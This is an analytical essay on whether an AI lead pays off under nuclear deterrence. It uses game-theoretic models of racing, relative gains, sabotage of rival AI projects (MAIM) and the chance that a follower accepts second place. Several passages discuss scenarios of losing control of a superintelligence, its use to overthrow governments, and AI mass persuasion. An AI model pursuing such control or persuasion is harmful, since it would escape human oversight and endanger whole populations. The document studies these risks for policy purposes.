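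Fear could also lead states to take precautions that make accidents more likely. Pimpale expects threatened governments to enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launching on warning and allow less time for decisions. Winter-Levy adds that they might give lower-ranking officers the authority to launch, in case an attack cut them off from their leaders. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. A state that feared an attack on its silos would give someone in his position less time to think. It might also try to sabotage its rival's AI projects before the rival's lead grew too large.

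Golden Dome has already had some of this effect, years before it could stop a large attack. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly accused Washington of seeking a "first strike" capability (Liang 2025, *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*). *Golden Dome for America*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes Chinese scholars who see the programme as a "fundamental break" with earlier American policy. Another CSIS piece, *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, calls the programme a reasonable response to the growing risk of war with Russia or China. The CBO said the strategic consequences of such a system are unclear because they depend on how capable an adversary believes it is.

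AI may make these fears harder to calm. Governments can count a rival's silos by satellite, and inspectors could count its interceptors, but outsiders can't easily check what a government's software finds in the images it collects. Lalwani and Winter-Levy recommend that governments review their nuclear systems for flaws that advanced AI could exploit and keep communication channels with rivals open. They also advise officials to be careful about claiming that AI will produce a decisive weapon, since rivals might believe them.

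## What an AI lead is worth while nuclear deterrence holds

If Fearon is right that no lead in AI would let a state disarm a nuclear rival, the rival is safe from conquest however far behind it falls. But governments also want allies, markets, disputed islands and politics free of foreign interference, and a leader in AI might gain some of these without threatening anyone's survival. Scholars of international relations had a similar debate in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly about trade.

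### Relative gains

A deal can make two states richer and still leave one of them further behind. The American political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation" (1988) that states often refuse such deals, because no world government protects them and a partner that gains more today could be a stronger enemy tomorrow. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as

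*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's, and *k* measures how much it minds the difference. If a deal gives one state 3 and the other 6, the first state's satisfaction is 3 when *k* is 0, nothing when *k* is 1, and −3 when *k* is 2. Grieco expected *k* to be higher between rivals than between allies. Selling advanced chips to a rival is therefore the kind of deal that he would expect to fail.

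Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that this concern impedes cooperation between two states when there are no others, but argued that it matters less as the number of states grows. Suppose a state gains 3 while its partner gains 6, and it compares itself with the average of all the other states. With only the partner to compare against, it falls behind by 3. If there is also a bystander that gains nothing, the others gain 3 on average and the state keeps pace. With three such bystanders, the average is 1.5 and the state pulls ahead by 1.5.

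Snidal's reply applies better to some countries than to others. India might lose ground to the United States by buying American AI, but it would gain on every country that did not buy. The United States and China mostly compare themselves with each other, so the two-state case fits them better.

### Powell's model

Grieco's *k* describes how much a state minds falling behind but does not explain why. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern to the constraints states face. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post on the dispute, compares this approach with that of economists, who assume that a firm wants profit whether it has many competitors or none, and explain differences in its behaviour by the market it is in.

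In Powell's model, each state cares only about its own welfare over time. Two states first decide how far to cooperate on trade, which may leave one richer than the other. The richer state can turn its wealth into military strength and so improve its chances in a war. Either state may then attack, and a state that wins no longer has to share with the loser. If the richer state would gain more from attacking than it would lose in the fighting, the poorer state will refuse a deal that would have made it better off, because the deal would also put it in danger. Otherwise the richer state has no reason to attack, and the poorer state can accept the deal.

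Suppose a state's income is 10 and a deal would raise it to 12, while its rival gains much more. If the deal also creates a 25 percent chance that the rival will conquer the state and leave it with nothing, the state's expected income is 12 × 0.75 = 9, and it should refuse. If secure nuclear weapons reduce that chance to 1 percent, its expected income is 11.88, and it should accept. The break-even chance is about 17 percent. In this example, the rival's gains matter to the state only because they could help the rival conquer it.

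Nuclear weapons also help cooperation by guaranteeing that both sides will still exist next year. The usual argument for cooperation relies on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In the blog post's example, each player loses 5 per round if both defect and 1 if both cooperate. Over three rounds, those losses add up to 15 and 3, so both players have a reason to build trust. But if one player can eliminate the other in the first round, they can't count on later rounds in which to benefit from that trust.

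Powell (1996) discusses the idea that an attacker gains from using force only when the distribution of power differs from the existing division of benefits by more than the cost of fighting. The gain from an attack is *p* − *s* − *c*, where *p* is the attacker's chance of winning everything in dispute, *s* is the share it already has, and *c* is the cost of fighting as a fraction of the prize. An AI lead raises *p* but does not change *s*.

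The table assumes the leader already has half the prize, its chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined capability, and an ordinary war would do it damage worth 0.1 of the prize. A nuclear follower has a 10 percent chance of retaliating and doing damage worth ten times the prize, which adds 1 to the leader's expected damage.

| Leader's capability relative to follower's | Chance of winning | Gain from attacking a non-nuclear follower | Gain from attacking a nuclear follower |
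|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | −0.10 | −1.10 |
| 2 times | 67% | 0.07 | −0.93 |
| 4 times | 80% | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| 16 times | 94% | 0.34 | −0.66 |

A leader more than 1.5 times as capable as the non-nuclear follower gains by attacking it, and the gain grows with the lead until victory is certain. The leader never gains by attacking the nuclear follower, since even certain victory would leave it 0.6 worse off. This holds only if the leader believes retaliation is reasonably likely. If it put the chance below 4 percent, a big enough lead would make the attack worthwhile.

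Powell's logic therefore implies that secure nuclear forces should make states care less about relative position in AI. The Cold War fits this only partly. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc until the 1990s, through a committee called CoCom, although both superpowers had had secure nuclear forces for decades. Western governments may have feared a conventional war in Europe, or doubted that the nuclear stalemate would last. Either motive would be compatible with Powell's model, but the episode shows that secure nuclear forces do not by themselves stop governments from caring about a rival's gains.

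Fearon (2018) offers another reason why relative strength might still matter. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and assumes that arms also influence how they settle other disputes. The states can cooperate by limiting their military competition, but only as far as the danger of war allows. A nuclear deterrent should loosen that limit, but the disputes would remain. Some of them are also relative by nature. When two states divide a border region, a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other, whatever either side thinks about relative gains.

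### Territory and war without nuclear weapons

A nuclear threat is believable only when the stakes are high. In the auction model, a state that values a stretch of mountains at 1 and would lose 99 in a nuclear war should accept at most a 1 percent risk of nuclear war. Its rival knows this, so a conventional battle may decide who keeps the mountains. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region and held some of it for months, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

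In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects that the first states to exploit AI on the battlefield may be able to seize or hold marginal territory of this kind. He compares this to how drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back the Russian army. A larger lead would make such victories easier, but nuclear weapons limit how much the winner could take. If the defender would lose 90 in a nuclear war, it should accept about a 1 percent risk of one over territory worth 1, 10 percent over territory worth 10, and 50 percent over territory worth 90. The gains from a lead therefore grow while the prizes are small and level off as the prize approaches something the defender would risk nuclear war to keep.

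Taiwan is a harder case because it has no nuclear weapons and nobody knows how much risk an American president would accept to defend it. Fearon suggests that much better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack. The United States and its partners could respond by hiding more of their conventional missiles on submarines, trucks and bombers. He thinks the time this takes could matter, so a few months' lead might be worth more here than in a contest between nuclear forces.

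Fearon also guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them. If so, a follower could hold its territory without matching the leader's AI, as long as it had enough drones, mines and targeting software to inflict unacceptable losses on an advancing force. Its safety would then depend more on its own absolute capability than on its gap with the leader.

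Only nine states have nuclear weapons. A leader's gains over the others aren't limited by anything like the nuclear ceiling in the table. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than any particular weapon. The marine chronometer, a clock built for merchant shipping, let sailors work out their longitude, and European navies could soon reach countries that had been beyond their range. Steamships and quinine, a drug against malaria, later helped European armies go further inland. None of the conquered countries could threaten London or Paris in return.

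A non-nuclear state has other protection. An ally may defend it, an occupier would have to govern a hostile population, and the leading state's armed forces can be slow to use what its scientists invent. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that a military unable to absorb AI is like a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. These obstacles slow a leader down, but a wider lead can overcome at least some of them, for instance by making an occupied population easier to police. A non-nuclear state that expected this would have a stronger reason to find a nuclear ally or build its own bomb.

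### Cyber intrusion

A hacker who steals a ministry's files or plants malicious code in a power company does too little damage for a threat of nuclear retaliation to be believable, and the victim may not know who did it. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, writes that great powers have struggled to deter the development and use of malicious cyber capabilities in general, though they have had more success deterring specific attacks. General deterrence would become harder if AI made intrusions easier and more frequent, since no single one would be serious enough to answer with force.

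By warning against specific attacks, a nuclear state gains some protection from the most serious ones, because the stakes are high enough for it to respond by raising the risk of nuclear war. A state leading in AI that threatened to shut down a nuclear rival's entire electricity grid would therefore take a much greater risk than one that quietly read its rival's email.

Below that level, the value of a lead depends mostly on how well the follower can defend itself. Suppose the follower's systems contain 1,000 flaws. The leader's AI can find 90 percent of them, while the follower's finds and repairs 60 percent. If the leader finds every flaw the follower does, 300 remain for it to exploit. If the leader's AI later finds 99 percent and the follower's finds and repairs 95 percent, only 40 remain, even though the follower is still behind. New software would add flaws, and some owners would be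 slow to make repairs, so the number would never reach zero. But the calculation suggests that a follower should care at least as much about repairing its own systems as about catching up.

The gap can still be wide, as the British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed. Fearon thinks a state able to remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its rival's communications could gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least in the short run. If both sides have similar abilities, he expects both to hesitate to start a complicated operation, because neither could be sure that its own systems were free of intruders.

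### Allies, customers and supplies

Third countries choose between the leader's offer and the follower's, so relative position seems to matter here almost by definition. How much it matters depends on how good the worse offer is. Suppose a country would gain 100 from using the leader's AI and 70 from using the follower's. The leader can then demand concessions worth up to 30 more than those the follower demands. If it asked for more, the country would do better to choose the follower. The concessions could include a vote at the United Nations, a military base or a promise not to buy from the rival.

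If both AI systems become twice as valuable, they are worth 200 and 140, and the leader can demand 60. The ratio has not changed, but the leader's bargaining power has doubled because it depends on the absolute difference. In this case, compounding growth would steadily increase what the follower has to concede, even if the ratio stayed the same.

But better AI may eventually be of little further use to customers. If the country could not gain more than 120 from any AI system, both offers would be worth 120 after the doubling, and the leader could demand nothing extra. Open-weight models make this more likely. The follower's product may soon be good enough for routine work such as translation or processing tax returns, though it may never be good enough for defence against the leader's own hackers.

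History suggests that a poorer country can win an ally away from a richer rival by making an adequate offer with fewer conditions. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union, a much poorer country, later paid for much of it and supplied engineers. The United States' greater wealth helped only when the government was willing to share it. Egypt moved back towards Washington in the 1970s, so such gains may not last for either side.

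The same calculation applies when the leader sells something that its rival needs. A refusal to sell chips does not threaten a state's survival, so threatening nuclear war over it would be absurd. Pruet and colleagues consider it a key uncertainty whether computing capability will become a decisive resource for national power. If it does, a supplier could demand concessions unrelated to AI from a state that has to buy or rent its computing abroad.

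A supplier loses power as the buyer develops substitutes, and the buyer may also control something the supplier needs. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. That autumn the United States and China suspended some of their restrictions on each other. China was behind in AI and chips, but it had a supply that the United States could not quickly replace. An AI lead is therefore worth most to a country that depends little on others, and no country is in that position yet.

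### Political subversion

A state can also try to weaken a rival by spreading lies, funding sympathetic politicians or stirring up quarrels among the rival's citizens. Nuclear weapons do little to prevent this, because the damage is gradual and the victim can rarely prove how much of it came from abroad. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. But persuading people in an experiment would not show that a foreign government could change the politics of a whole country, where people hear from many competing sources.

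Fearon expects AI to make influence campaigns more effective, but he thinks they will mostly produce distrust and division, as social media already has, and that this doesn't need much help from AI. If he is right, a larger AI lead soon stops adding much to what these campaigns can do. A poor state or a small group could do nearly as much harm with last year's open model as the leader could with its best one, and the leader's own citizens would be exposed too. A country's losses would depend mainly on how much its people trust one another and its institutions.

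The return on an AI lead would not level off if AI could persuade most of a population to believe whatever its owner wanted. Fearon calls this a "God-like power" and considers it fanciful. An AI leader with this power could persuade a nuclear-armed government to surrender without having to defeat its nuclear force. Rendall and colleagues object to Fearon's general approach to superintelligence, because a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Their objection is logically fair, but it gives no estimate of how likely mass persuasion is. Long experience of advertising and propaganda suggests that mass persuasion is difficult, although none of that experience involved a superintelligence.

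### A shrinking share of the world economy

Even if a state lost little in each of these ways, it could still become unimportant. Suppose the leader starts with 25 percent of world output, a nuclear-armed follower with 20 percent and everyone else with 55. Suppose the leader's economy then grows by 20 percent a year, as in the more extreme forecasts about AI, while the others grow by 3 percent.

| | Output now | Output after 20 years | Share now | Share after 20 years |
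|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 25 | 958 | 25% | 88% |
| Follower | 20 | 36 | 20% | 3% |
| Everyone else | 55 | 99 | 55% | 9% |

The follower's people would be on average 81 percent richer if its population had not grown, and nobody would have invaded. But companies everywhere would design their products for the leader's market, and scientists would move to its laboratories. The leader could outbid the follower for anything scarce, such as minerals or help from a well-placed ally. It would have much of the influence that states used to fight for. Rendall and colleagues worry that superintelligence could take the world "from anarchy to hierarchy", and an economic lead this large might do so without a war.

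The Soviet Union's decline shows that a secure second-strike capability can protect a state's borders from invasion without protecting its alliances, its political system or its unity. The Soviet Union had more warheads than any other state when its allies in Eastern Europe abandoned communism in 1989, and it still had them when it broke up in 1991, though no foreign army had defeated it. The causes of the collapse were largely internal, so the case does not show that falling behind economically destroys a nuclear state.

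Britain shows that a shrinking share of world output need not be a disaster. It produced roughly 9 percent of the total in 1870 and produces 2 or 3 percent now, yet the average Briton is several times richer. Most Britons would probably not exchange their lives for those of 1870 to regain the empire and influence their country has lost. How much a government should fear marginalisation depends on whether it wants its people to live well or wants to shape what happens elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues add that rapid growth might ease international tensions by making scarcity a less common cause of conflict.

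In response to the fear of being outgrown by a rival, Fearon argues that a larger economy no longer gives a country control of more territory. The United States, China and South Korea could all become many times richer and still be unable to invade North Korea safely. He concludes that an AI-driven boom would not give a country a meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, at least for taking the rival's land or replacing its government.

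Nuclear deterrence addresses the fear of conquest but not the loss of markets and influence. North Korea is secure, poor and isolated, and few governments would be satisfied with a second place like that. But sanctions and its own policies explain much of its poverty, so a country that trails in AI with open trade and a normal economy should do much better.

Fearon's reply also assumes that the follower can keep paying for a survivable force. In the example above, if the leader spent 3 percent of its output on its military, that would be 0.75 at the start, less than 4 percent of the follower's economy. Twenty years later it would be about 29, or four-fifths of everything the follower produced. A deterrent is cheaper than the forces needed to defeat it, but perhaps not by enough to make up for that gap in spending. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold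 from 2030, so that a decade brings a century's progress. Submarines designed to stay hidden for forty years would then face sensors their designers had never expected, and the follower would have to replace them with a small fraction of the leader's budget.

The leader's nuclear weapons also protect its data centres and factories from attack, so the follower cannot safely use force to stop the gap from growing. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless, although they think either might risk war if it saw the other on the verge of a decisive advantage. Slow economic decline has no such moment, because each year's growth looks harmless. By the time the follower's share has fallen to 3 percent, the leader may no longer need to take its objections seriously on anything short of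 the follower's survival.

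## When rivals can stop racing, and what second place costs

A state with a secure nuclear deterrent can fall behind in AI and be safe from invasion, but it may lose markets, allies and influence year after year. Whether it can stop racing without serious loss depends on how much it would gain from one more advance while its rival keeps going.

### Where each side can stop

Suppose a state values complete safety from attack at 100, and *n* warheads that would reach their targets provide safety worth 100(1 − e^(−*n*/20)). Each warhead costs 1, so the state should keep buying until the next one adds less than 1, which happens at about 32. This calculation doesn't include the rival's arsenal. If the rival went from 300 warheads to 3,000, 32 arriving warheads would still be enough, although the state might have to own more, or hide them better, to be sure that 32 arrive.

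Suppose two states divide a prize of 100 in proportion to what each spends on winning it. If one spends 4, the other does best by spending 16, which wins it 80. The first should then raise its spending to 24, and the second should respond with 25. They end up spending 25 each and splitting the prize, which leaves each with 25. If both had spent 1, each would have had 49. But a state that expected its rival to stop at 1 would do best by spending 9, which would leave it with 81 and the rival with 9, so neither side can safely stop alone.

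A race of this second kind can also end because one side gives up. If the rival spends 100, the state cannot win enough to cover its costs, however much it spends. Accepting second place is then the sensible choice, even though second place is no safer than before.

When AI capability compounds, a state that pauses alone falls further behind its rival the longer it waits. If capability doubles every four months, a two-year pause leaves it behind by a factor of 64. China kept a small nuclear force for decades without a comparable disadvantage, until improvements in American sensors and missiles began to worry it.

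A plateau makes it safe to stop racing, but rivals may still continue. The superpowers kept building nuclear weapons long after they had reached one, partly for domestic reasons, and a government could do the same in AI.

### Tan's two thresholds

Tan puts the contrast between the nuclear standoff and the AI race into two formulas. In the nuclear case, a state is deciding whether to launch a first strike. The strike costs *I* and has a probability *p* of disarming the rival, which would win the state a prize *V*. If it fails, the rival retaliates and does damage *D*. Waiting is worth 0, because a rival that also fears retaliation stays put. Striking pays only if *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* is above 0, so the prize has to be larger than

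(*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

In the AI case, the state is deciding whether to deploy AGI before its rival does. Now *p* is the chance that the AI does what its makers intend. If it does not, the result is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*, whichever of them deployed it. If all goes well, the follower gets a share *S* of the prize and the leader gets the rest. The payoffs are

leader: *p*(1 − *S*)*V* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

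follower: *pSV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

The term (1 − *p*)*D* is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever the prize is larger than

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*)

Tan sets *S* at about zero. The table uses that value and *I* = 1.

| *p* | Prize that justifies a nuclear first strike, *D* = 100 | The same, *D* = 1,000 | Prize that justifies deploying AGI first, any *D* |
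|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 112 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 1,002 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 910 | 9,010 | 10 |

A tenfold increase in the destructiveness of nuclear war raises the threshold for a first strike roughly tenfold, but the same increase for an AI catastrophe leaves the AI threshold unchanged. A better-protected nuclear force also makes an attack much less attractive by lowering *p*, while nothing the follower owns has that effect in the AI formula.

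Tan calls the range of prizes for which deploying has a negative expected value but is still better than coming second the "suicide region". With *p* = 0.9 and *D* = 100, it runs from 1.1 to 12.2. For a prize of 5, a state's expected loss is 6.5 if it deploys and 10 if it comes second.

The race also shortens safety research. Tan assumes that *p* rises with the time *t* spent on that research, as 1 − e^(−λ*t*). For a prize of 5, a racing state prefers to lead once *p* reaches 20 percent, while a state with no rival would wait until *p* reached about 96 percent. If λ were 0.5 a year, the racing state would deploy after about five months and the state with no rival after six and a half years.

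The incentive to race is stronger if each state thinks itself more careful than the other. Suppose a government puts its own chance of keeping control at 90 percent and its rival's at 85. Deploying first then spares it an expected loss of 5, more than the 1 it loses by racing, so it should race even if the prize is worth nothing. Tan also doubts that a serious accident would calm the race. Governments might fear a catastrophe more afterward, but the added fear would apply equally to leading and following, so it wouldn't change whether they race. If each government thinks itself more careful than its rival, the added fear would speed up the race.

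### What the cancellation depends on

Tan assumes, but does not derive, that the winner takes nearly everything, and the threshold is very sensitive to this assumption. If the follower's share, *S*, were 45 percent, the threshold at *p* = 0.9 would be 11 instead of 1.1, and at 50 percent no prize would justify rushing. Fearon's account suggests that *S* could be well above zero for a follower with a secure nuclear force, at least if the prize is mainly safety and self-government.

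A second assumption, which matters as much and is easier to miss, is that somebody deploys AGI now. Tan compares only leading with following. If neither state deployed, neither would risk the catastrophe. The next table adds that possibility, with *p* = 0.9, *I* = 1, *D* = 100 and *S* = 0. It also assumes that if both race, each has an even chance of winning and only the winner incurs *I*.

| Prize | Neither deploys | Deploying while the rival waits | Waiting while the rival deploys | Both race |
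|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −6.5 | −10 | −8.25 |
| 20 | 0 | 7 | −10 | −1.5 |
| 30 | 0 | 16 | −10 | 3 |

With a prize of 20, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people in the industry often describe the race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises their argument that if they don't build the technology, someone worse will. With a prize of 30, racing has a positive expected value even when both sides do it, so neither has a reason to stop.

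With a prize of 5, which lies inside the suicide region, a state that expects its rival to wait does better by waiting too. It should race only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is above 79 percent. That threshold falls to 33 percent at a prize of 10 and to 4 percent at 12. So when catastrophe is bad enough relative to the prize, Tan's payoffs allow both sides to hold back, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

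Tan would reply that his model starts when the race is already under way, so a state should treat its rival's acceleration as given. The evidence that the race is under way is mixed. American companies openly aim for AGI, and President Trump has promised to keep the United States ahead. But Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, fear of a Chinese sprint is a weaker reason for the United States to hurry than it sounds, although China could change course before anyone outside noticed.

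### Cooperation before the race starts

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the choice at an earlier stage. Two countries decide once, at the same time, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to speed up and spend less on reducing risk. Exactly one develops AGI first and receives a payoff of *A*. The other receives *B*, which is positive because it can still adopt AGI that somebody else developed. They find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides of a rushed AGI exceed the advantage of being first.

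In a simplified version, let first place be worth *A* = 10 and second place *B* = 4, and let rushing impose an expected accident loss *C* on both countries. If neither rushes, each has an even chance of being first and expects 7. If one rushes alone, it is certain to be first and expects 10 − *C*, so restraint holds if *C* is above 3. That threshold would be 5 if *B* were zero and 0.5 if *B* were 9. The more second place is worth, the smaller the expected loss needed to keep both countries from rushing. But if one country has already started rushing, the other still does better by joining in, which is the situation Tan starts from.

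In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) adds accumulating risks, such as misuse and loss of control, to such games and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. This seems plausible, since a danger that grows with each step gives the players a reason to stop even if the first step was worth taking.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would overwhelm any other military. If so, China or Russia would have a reason to attack an American project before it finished. Losing control of a system that powerful would also be terrible, and the few people who did control it could overthrow their own government. A state that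 believed all this should prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

They illustrate the dilemma with invented payoffs. Each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to cooperate, which is why they say compliance checks can be far from perfect. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, though, the threshold would be 50 percent, so the argument holds only if the dangers of racing are extreme and governments see them that way.

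In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. To prevent that, an agreement would have to cut the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, which would require good but not perfect inspections.

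### Whether any amount of AI is enough

A nuclear state can stop racing once enough of its warheads would get through. The nearest equivalent in AI would be capability good enough for defence: repairing networks, hiding launchers and submarines, and making sure orders to retaliate arrive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. The advice may suit a follower even better than a leader, because a follower gives up less by not trying to win.

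How far behind such a state could stay depends on its defences. Random submarine routes and launch systems with no outside connection barely depend on how good the rival's AI is. Other defences, such as finding software flaws before an intruder does, have to keep up with it to some degree. Suppose a follower can defend itself as long as the leader is no more than four times as capable. If capability doubles every eight months, the follower can be up to 16 months behind. If it doubles every four months, the limit is eight months, and if it doubles every month, two. Chinese models are six to nine months behind, which would be well within the limit at the first pace, close to it at the second and well past it at the third. Nobody knows whether four is the right figure, and it probably differs between kinds of attack.

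So a state could have enough AI this year and too little next year, even if its own AI hasn't declined. A warhead stockpile can also become too small when a rival's missiles become more accurate, but a rival needs years to build better missiles.

A rival could also stay close behind the leader. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney points out that no single threshold decides the race. Reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy. The size of the gap matters, and China would be unlikely to lose its standing as a great power if it stayed nearly as capable. A follower might keep up by copying quickly, or even by stealing the leader's models well into an intelligence explosion. Delaney adds that with far fewer chips, China might not be competitive even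 with the same models.

Katzke and Futerman think that if progress were gradual, its benefits would spread across borders and the leader would probably never pull far enough away to dominate. Their argument and Delaney's both weaken Tan's assumption that second place is worth nothing, but only if progress is slow enough for copying to work.

Keeping close is also a form of racing, though a cheaper and perhaps slower one. Tan cites an older result by the economist Helen Weeds, who showed that rivals facing enough uncertainty may all hold back, like marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint. Two states that each wanted only to stay near the other could do the same, until either thought the finish was near and the winner would take everything.

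### Sabotage instead of keeping up

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a way for a state to protect itself without matching its rival's AI. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. They might begin by hacking a training run to spoil it, and could go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI states are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear which steps would provoke which response, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

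If it worked, MAIM would give a follower something like a second-strike capability, since breaking a data centre takes much less skill than building a better model. But a retaliatory nuclear strike does damage that the attacker cannot undo, whereas sabotage mostly delays the victim. A state with a nine-month lead that lost six months to sabotage would still be three months ahead. The saboteur would have to keep succeeding while the victim spread out and protected its computers.

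Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives a personal estimate of how likely each claim is if the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Its nuclear deterrent might survive; its leaders may not foresee the effects |
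| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% | Fear of retaliation; hope of catching up instead |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% | Hardened or scattered data centres; belief that China is bluffing |

Multiplying Delaney's estimates for each step gives about 25 percent. If each estimate were ten points lower, the result would be 15 percent, and if each were ten points higher, it would be 39 percent. So even someone ten points more optimistic than Delaney about every step should not count on MAIM.

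Critics object that there is no clear point at which to strike. Unlike a nuclear launch, computing power and training runs grow a little at a time, so a leader could keep each step too small to justify an attack. Delaney replies that vague red lines can deter too. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, and it is probably more careful as a result. A state could also start with minor sabotage to show where its limits are. This answer is reasonable as long as the other side reads the signals correctly, which is less likely in a crisis.

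The risk of war is harder to judge. No nuclear power has bombed another's industry on its home soil. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, when China could not have struck back at American cities, but decided against it. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in its development, which would make preventive war less likely but also make the threat of sabotage less believable.

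MAIM also conflicts with other goals. Delaney notes that a government that wanted it to work should not secure its laboratories too well, because rivals need to be able to see what is going on and interfere. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want tight security to keep models away from terrorists. It would be hard to design security that stopped a well-funded terrorist group but let in the Chinese intelligence services.

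Delaney thinks the threat of sabotage could last only if each side could check that the other was complying. China might also have to accept limits on its own AI, since a country that sabotaged its rival while racing ahead itself would probably provoke escalation. The arrangement would then look much like an arms control treaty, with sabotage as the penalty for cheating.

### What a state would need to accept second place

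A follower that agreed to stop would depend on the leader's conduct for as long as the lead lasted. It would probably ask for a share of the benefits, and in Tan's model that share would have to be large. With *p* = 0.9, promising the follower 10 percent raises the prize needed to justify rushing only from 1.1 to 1.4, and promising 25 percent raises it to 2.2. Raising it to 23, the point at which deploying is good for the two states combined, would take a share of almost 48 percent. A moderate share has more effect in the version of the RAND game above, where raising *B* from 0 to 4 cuts the gain from rushing by two fifths.

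Tan also suggests that whoever deploys first should put down a large deposit beforehand and lose it if the system has no independent safety certificate. A deposit of 20 would raise his threshold from 1.1 to 3.3. To match the interests of both states, the deposit would have to be twice the damage of a global catastrophe, which he concedes nobody could pay. A third party would also have to hold the money, because no court could collect it from a state.

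A promise to share, like other promises a state makes before it becomes stronger, may not hold once it has the upper hand. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say before gaining a decisive advantage that would bind it afterwards. One idea is to train the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build a replacement without that rule. China would have to be able to check that the rule was there and worked, and the American government might not want to restrict itself. Delaney also notes that a leader able to crush a rival might decide that trade was worth more than conquest. The follower's safety would then depend on the leader's preferences, which could change with the next president.

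Access to the leader's systems is easier to arrange, but the leader can withdraw it just as easily. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cited undefined security concerns and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were unavailable to everyone for several weeks as a result. A government that gave up its own AI programme in return for access would have good reason to ask for a copy of the model and the chips to run it, because nobody can switch those off from abroad.

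Limits that the follower could verify would be worth more than either promise, but inspections can reveal too much. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control treaties are rare because checks thorough enough to prove compliance often expose other military secrets. According to Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, this problem is smallest when a technology's military uses are easy to distinguish from its civilian ones and the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but think a superintelligence project would meet both because it would need the very largest data centres.

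Katzke and Futerman's argument was stronger when they made it in December 2024. Companies now use the same data centres to serve customers and to do AI research. If a software loop can run on existing chips, inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing as well as where they were. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that control would be harder if training were spread across many sites or needed much less computing power.

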